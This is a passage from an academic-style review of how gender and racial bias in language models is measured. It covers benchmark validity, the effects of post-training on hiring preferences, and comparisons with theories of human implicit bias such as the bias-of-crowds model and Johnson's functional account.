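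Later work has found similar problems with tests that use prompts. Havinga cites a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues in which standard bias scores did not reliably track bias in more realistic use. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025), researchers trained speech-processing models to answer multiple-choice questions about gender in particular ways, and found that this behaviour did not carry over reliably to longer answers. Jung and colleagues' sexism questionnaire also did not identify the models with the most stereotyped letters.

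Remedies for bias can also fail in realistic settings. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring gaps in simplified tests but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail. A company that relied on the simplified test would wrongly conclude that the instructions had solved the problem.

Havinga gave the same decision models a short test and a task closer to their intended use. The short test used BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. One model, Jev, got a perfect result on the gender questions because it never chose either person. The other task consisted of 70 decisions about matters such as loans, transplants and visas, with the person's gender, age and race varied. On this task, Jev and four other models gave women significantly more favourable answers than men. The effect was small,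 at most 1.5 percentage points in the average probability of a favourable answer for any of the models, but it did not show up in Jev's BBQ result.

Measured bias also depends on how an application uses the answers. Developers of decision models recommend acting only on answers above a confidence cut-off. On these BBQ questions, IBM's granite-switch chose a person in 347 answers, and 76% of those followed the stereotype. With the cut-off, 212 of those answers remained, and 85% of them followed the stereotype. The number of stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180, but their share rose, so whether the cut-off reduced bias depends on which figure a researcher reports.

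If a test does not predict realistic behaviour, researchers should run the same reliability checks on the realistic task as on the test, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If the task passes, they should limit their conclusions to the test itself, or build a new test with the prompts, options and cut-offs that the application will use.

### A reliable score that fails

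One of Havinga's tests produced a score that passes the reliability checks but fails the later ones. A researcher might use it to find out whether clef-flash, a decision model from Cloudflare, assumes that a child is a girl when nothing indicates the child's gender. The model is given eight phrases without a gender cue and has to say whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child wrote each one. With six wordings and three orders of the options, the test takes 144 requests.

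Clef-flash gives the same answers when the requests are repeated one at a time. Across all the wordings and orders, its answer is "girl" 123 times (85%). This looks like a strong and stable bias.

The probabilities are less lopsided than the answers. If only "girl" and "boy" count, clef-flash gives them average probabilities of 59% and 41%. A model with exactly these probabilities for every phrase would always answer "girl", so a moderate preference can produce very lopsided answers. Only 3 of the 123 "girl" answers meet the recommended cut-off for confidence.

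The score's failure is clearer when the researcher adds "can't tell" to the options, because Clef-flash then chooses it for all eight phrases. The 85% shows which gender the model guesses when it has to pick one, but it isn't evidence that the model assumes a gender when it can decline to guess.

Van der Wal notes that validity is strictly a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the score itself. The 85% would be a useful warning to a school whose software allowed only the three original answers, because the software would label most of these phrases as written by girls. The school could probably fix this by adding "can't tell" as an option.

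## Comparing where human and machine bias come from

When a school's software labels most phrases as written by girls, the bias could come from the model itself, the prompt that allows only three answers, or the text the model learned from. People seldom ask where a person's prejudice comes from because they assume it belongs to whoever shows it, though some psychologists now doubt this.

### A person, a population or a record of a culture

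Most researchers who give psychological tests to models treat each model as one person, as Jung and colleagues did with the sexism inventory. The best argument for this is that models, like people, differ in how they answer the same questions. Cohen and Kincaid, for example, found far more interference from stereotypes in Claude Sonnet 4 than in GPT-5. An employer who uses a particular model also wants to know how that one behaves.

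Lin and Li take the comparison further and liken models to people who suppress overt prejudice under social pressure without losing it. Cohen and Kincaid reject this reading, arguing that models have no attitudes or beliefs and that interference shows only how a model resolves a conflict between two pairings. Researchers can accept this and still score each model separately and compare the scores, because doing so doesn't require assuming that models have attitudes.

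A model also resembles a population, because a prompt can make it write as almost anyone. It could fill in the sexism inventory as a retired colonel or as a gender studies student, presumably with very different scores. Apsel and Jones cite research in which personas (descriptions of a character for the model to play) with different social identities shifted models' answers in stereotyped directions. On this view, a model's usual chatbot manner is one more character, and the model has a spread of scores instead of a single level of sexism.

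The third possibility is that a model is a record of a culture. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, argue that a chatbot's biased answers reflect the texts it learned from. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found many stereotypes shared by all the models they tested. But the harmful ones were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and they changed with the language of the prompt. We would expect this variation if a model draws on the writing of whichever culture the prompt brings up. The record is edited, though, because developers adjust the model after it has learned from the text.

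The three views can all be partly true. They matter because they call for different samples:

| If a model is like | A sample consists of | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Many different models | There are few, and many are closely related |
| A population | One model under many personas | The researcher chooses the personas |
| A record of a culture | Texts, or models trained on different texts | Post-training alters the record |

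### What a sample of models would be

Psychologists validate a questionnaire by giving it to many people and studying how their answers differ. Factor analysis, for example, requires answers that vary from person to person. Psychologists use it to look for groups of statements on which the same people tend to score high, which can show whether hostile and benevolent sexism are two attitudes or one.

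Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because it is unclear what would count as individual differences between models. Two models can differ in size, training text or post-training, and none of these obviously corresponds to the difference between two people. Their 17 models included four sizes of Gemma 3, which are not really four independent respondents. Repeated runs of one model do not solve this either, because they differ only through random sampling.

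With personas, a researcher can create as many respondents as they want. Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who added random personas to their prompts and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But the researcher may build the result into the prompts. Suppose half the personas are traditional men, and they agree with both hostile and benevolent statements. The two subscales will then be correlated, but only because the model can play a traditional man.

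Jung and colleagues also mention two studies that applied factor analysis to models' answers on personality tests. In both studies, the models' answers formed arbitrary groups that did not match the groups found in people's answers. A subscale average that is meaningful for people may therefore combine unrelated answers when a model takes the test.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether one model writes weaker letters for Kelly than for Joseph. To answer it, they need a sample of prompts and letters, but not a sample of models.

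### What people have besides associations

People and models both learn which things tend to occur together. Apsel and Jones describe experiments in which people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They can then judge fairly well whether new strings fit the rules, but they do worse when they have to put their reasoning into words. Language models also do worse on such tasks when they reason step by step. A child who mostly meets female nurses could learn to associate nursing with women in this way, and so could a model whose training text mostly calls nurses "she".

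Human bias can also come from people's own interests. A man who judges a woman belongs to one of the two groups and may gain or lose from the decision. Glick and Fiske's theory of hostile and benevolent sexism depends on such interests. For example, a manager who sees a female colleague as a rival has a motive for hostility beyond any association he has learned.

A model has no gender, rivals or partner. It can reproduce what hostile managers have written, but the hostility of its output should depend on how closely the prompt resembles such writing, not on any personal stake.

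People can also notice a stereotype and hold it back because they disapprove of it. The nearest equivalent in a model is the effect of reasoning, which lowered some models' stereotype scores. Apsel and Jones considered that the reasoning could either bring in, from the start, what the model learned about fairness or suppress a stereotyped first answer. Only the second would look much like self-control, though the developer would still have chosen the standard. Reading the models' written reasoning might help distinguish the two explanations.

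### What each stage of training adds

If a developer publishes a version of a model from each stage of training, researchers can compare the model with a copy that never went through the later stages. They have no equivalent for people, such as a copy of the same person who never went to school.

Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on pairs of sentences. The model preferred the gender stereotype in 64.7% of pairs after the instruction stage, 65.9% after training on preferred answers and 65.0% at the last step they tested, where 50% would mean no preference. The later stages evidently changed this preference very little.

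The number of women in OLMo 3's stories changed much more. In the study by Gadhia and colleagues, the odds of a worker being female were 2.3 times the base model's after the instruction stage, 2.8 times after the next stage, and 3.1 times after the last. Part of the first increase could come from the prompts, because the base model received the opening of a first-person description to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write a story. But all three later versions received the same kind of prompt, so the difference in prompts cannot explain the rise from 2.3 to 3.1.

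Some of the surplus of women also existed before post-training. In nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model implied a higher share of women than US labour statistics show.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, stories about men were more varied in content after every stage of post-training than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the instruction stage, and not significantly more varied after the other two. Although the final model writes about women more often, its stories about them gained less variety than its stories about men.

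### Whether post-training explains gaps that favour women

The largest comparison of models before and after post-training is a hiring study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). The researchers built candidate profiles from labour-market data for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. They tested 29 models, and all 20 that had been through post-training favoured women. On average, these 20 models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, about the same effect as an extra year of education. In earlier audits of human employers, women's advantage was about 4%.

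Ten pairs of models differed only in whether they had been through post-training. The gender gap was measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. Post-training raised this measure by 0.101, or 396%, which implies an increase from about 0.026 to 0.127. Women's selection rate therefore went from just under 3% higher than men's to just over 13% higher.

This is good evidence that post-training enlarges the gap, but less clear evidence that it creates a preference for women. The base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including the qualifications. Post-training multiplied the weight of each qualification by about 3.4 to 4.5 and women's advantage by about 5, so relative to qualifications, gender counted only about 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as before. Much of the increase in women's advantage could come from models learning to do the task,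 which would make an existing preference visible.

Such a preference could come from ordinary text. Charlesworth and colleagues found that English texts associate women with good things. PsyPost's *Pro-female and anti-male biases are more influential than race and other factors* (2023) reports that the implicit evaluations of nearly 6,000 people also generally favoured women over men.

The models' racial bias is harder to explain as imitation of society. Human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, while the post-trained models favoured Black candidates by 9%. Post-training does not help every disadvantaged group, however, since it more than doubled the models' penalty for disabled candidates.

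Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because disabled people are under-represented in post-training data. In OLMo 3's safety examples, content arguing for equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender. The explanation is plausible, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and these three don't fit perfectly. Race had more of this content than gender, yet the models' average advantage for Black candidates was smaller than for women.

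The effect of post-training on women depends on what their profiles contain. It increased the credit women received for general skills and work experience, but also introduced an extra penalty for women whose profiles lacked information about work experience. An audit with detailed CVs could therefore find a larger advantage for women than one with sparse CVs.

The size of the gap also varies by developer. In the Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, women's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations for GPT-4o, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama result could be due to chance. Different post-training methods could produce this variation, but so could different training texts.

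### The bias of crowds

In 2017, the psychologists Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that implicit bias is better understood as a feature of situations than of people. They called this the "bias of crowds", after the "wisdom of crowds", in which many unreliable guesses average out to a good estimate. In their view, a social environment makes some associations come to mind more easily. Each person's score on an implicit bias test fluctuates, but the average score across many people reflects the environment they share.

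*Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes a study in which students at 18 universities took an implicit test of racial bias twice. The correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.25, but the correlation between a university's two averages was 0.72. When the researchers shuffled the students into random groups, the correlation between group averages fell to about the level for individuals, so the universities really did differ.

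A very small effect of place can produce such stable averages. If place accounts for a share *ρ* of the variation in scores and the rest is random, the expected correlation between two averages of *n* people is

$$r = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If place accounts for 2% of the variation and each university tests 100 students, the correlation is 2/2.98, or 0.67, even though knowing a person's university barely helps predict their score.

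Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that stable averages do not show that bias belongs to places. Even if bias is a trait of individuals that researchers measure badly, averaging removes the noise and produces stable results. In a simulation, they removed the highest scorers from high-bias universities and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones, and the universities' averages became less stable. Payne and colleagues reply that some of the high scorers may have scored high because of where they were, for example because they passed a Confederate monument on the way to class.

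Connor and Evers also showed that average scores differ by day of the week, and are highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The averages were very stable (a correlation of 0.95), although the day explained only 0.01% of the variation between people. They considered it absurd to conclude that bias belongs to weekdays. Payne and colleagues replied that even a tiny difference could matter across a whole country if it predicted discrimination.

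The two sides largely agree on the statistics but disagree about whether a stable average is a property of people or of their environments. Moving people at random between environments would be more informative than reanalysing the same scores.

Galvan and Payne apply the same idea to ChatGPT. It refused to tell a racist joke, but when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi asked it for code to identify good scientists by race and gender, the code selected only white men. Galvan and Payne observe that people readily blame a chatbot's environment for its bias, but blame a person's character for the same associations.

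Galvan and Payne's account partly fits language models, because one letter depends mostly on chance, while several hundred reveal a stable tendency that comes largely from other people's writing. The account is less able to explain differences between models. It treats people sampled from the same place as largely interchangeable, so models trained on similar web text should also be similar. But the models in Hoffstedde and colleagues' study differed a lot in how strongly they favoured women. An explanation based only on the environment leaves out what each developer did after training the model on that text.

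"Situation" also covers two things that are separate in a model. The training text is like the place where a person grew up, and its effects last until the developer changes the model. The prompt is like the room the person is in now, and a user can change it in seconds. A result that varies with the prompt therefore does not show that the training text had little influence.

### Johnson's functional account

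In *Varieties of Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) argues that people and programs can share a bias without sharing a mental state. In her example, Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T rejects her because he believes women are bad at abstract thinking. Ms. O believes in equality but feels, for reasons she cannot explain, that Mary is unsuitable. MatGPT, a program trained on the careers of past students, also rejects her. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

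For Johnson, a bias is whatever systematically guides a conclusion when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which helps people tell whether a shaded circle is a bump or a hollow. That bias is usually helpful, so Johnson does not treat bias as bad by definition. A program that learns from examples also needs some bias to draw any conclusion about a new case.

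Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* shows how a program can act on a stereotype without containing a rule that states it. The program in the example stores people's ages and whether each person is good with computers. To classify a new person, it finds the five people closest in age and takes a majority vote. If most older people in the data are bad with computers, it will classify a new older person the same way. Johnson calls this a "truly implicit" bias and argues that people can have such biases too. For example, Ms. O may be comparing Mary with the mathematicians she remembers, without holding any hidden belief about women.

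The account handles the differences between people and models well, mainly because it does not mention motives or feelings. It also covers gaps that favour women, since it counts any systematic step from gender to a conclusion as bias. But because it leaves out motives and feelings, it does not predict how a bias will behave in a new situation. For example, pride might make Mr. T more hostile if Mary criticised his books, but MatGPT would have no such motive.

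Johnson recognises that similar outputs can come from different reasoning, and that remedies have to fit the process behind the bias. An argument might change Mr. T's mind, but MatGPT would need different training examples. This difference in process also helps explain why the sexism inventory works better on people. Mr. T's attitude can affect both his answers to a questionnaire and his decisions about applicants, but a model's answers and decisions do not necessarily have the same source.

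In a rival account, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. By this definition, a 13% advantage for women is a bias if employers should treat identical candidates alike, but perhaps not if they should compensate for past exclusion. Researchers who use Kelly's account must therefore defend their standard of comparison, while those who use Johnson's can identify a bias before they agree on whether it is wrong.

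### One model and many employers

Human recruiters differ in their biases. Kline and colleagues found that some large American companies favoured women and others favoured men, so an applicant rejected by one might do better at the next. By contrast, employers who use the same model may all make the same mistake about the same applicant.

Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified woman. If their mistakes are independent, an average of two will wrongly reject her, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always gives her the same answer, the average is still two, but she has a 20% chance of being rejected by all ten. An audit of only the average rejection rate would show no difference between the two cases.

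Recruiters share some stereotypes, so their mistakes are not independent. Employers who use the same model may have different prompts and vacancies, so the model's mistakes may vary between them. Using several models would help if their mistakes differed, but it would not remove a bias they share. All 20 post-trained models in Wang and colleagues' study favoured women, and Le Jeune and colleagues found many stereotypes in every model they tested.

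A shared model also makes some problems easier to correct. Wang and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of companies, which regulators can address one by one. A developer who fixes a model can change the results for every employer who uses it. But an update could introduce a new bias just as widely, so employers would have to repeat their audits after each one.
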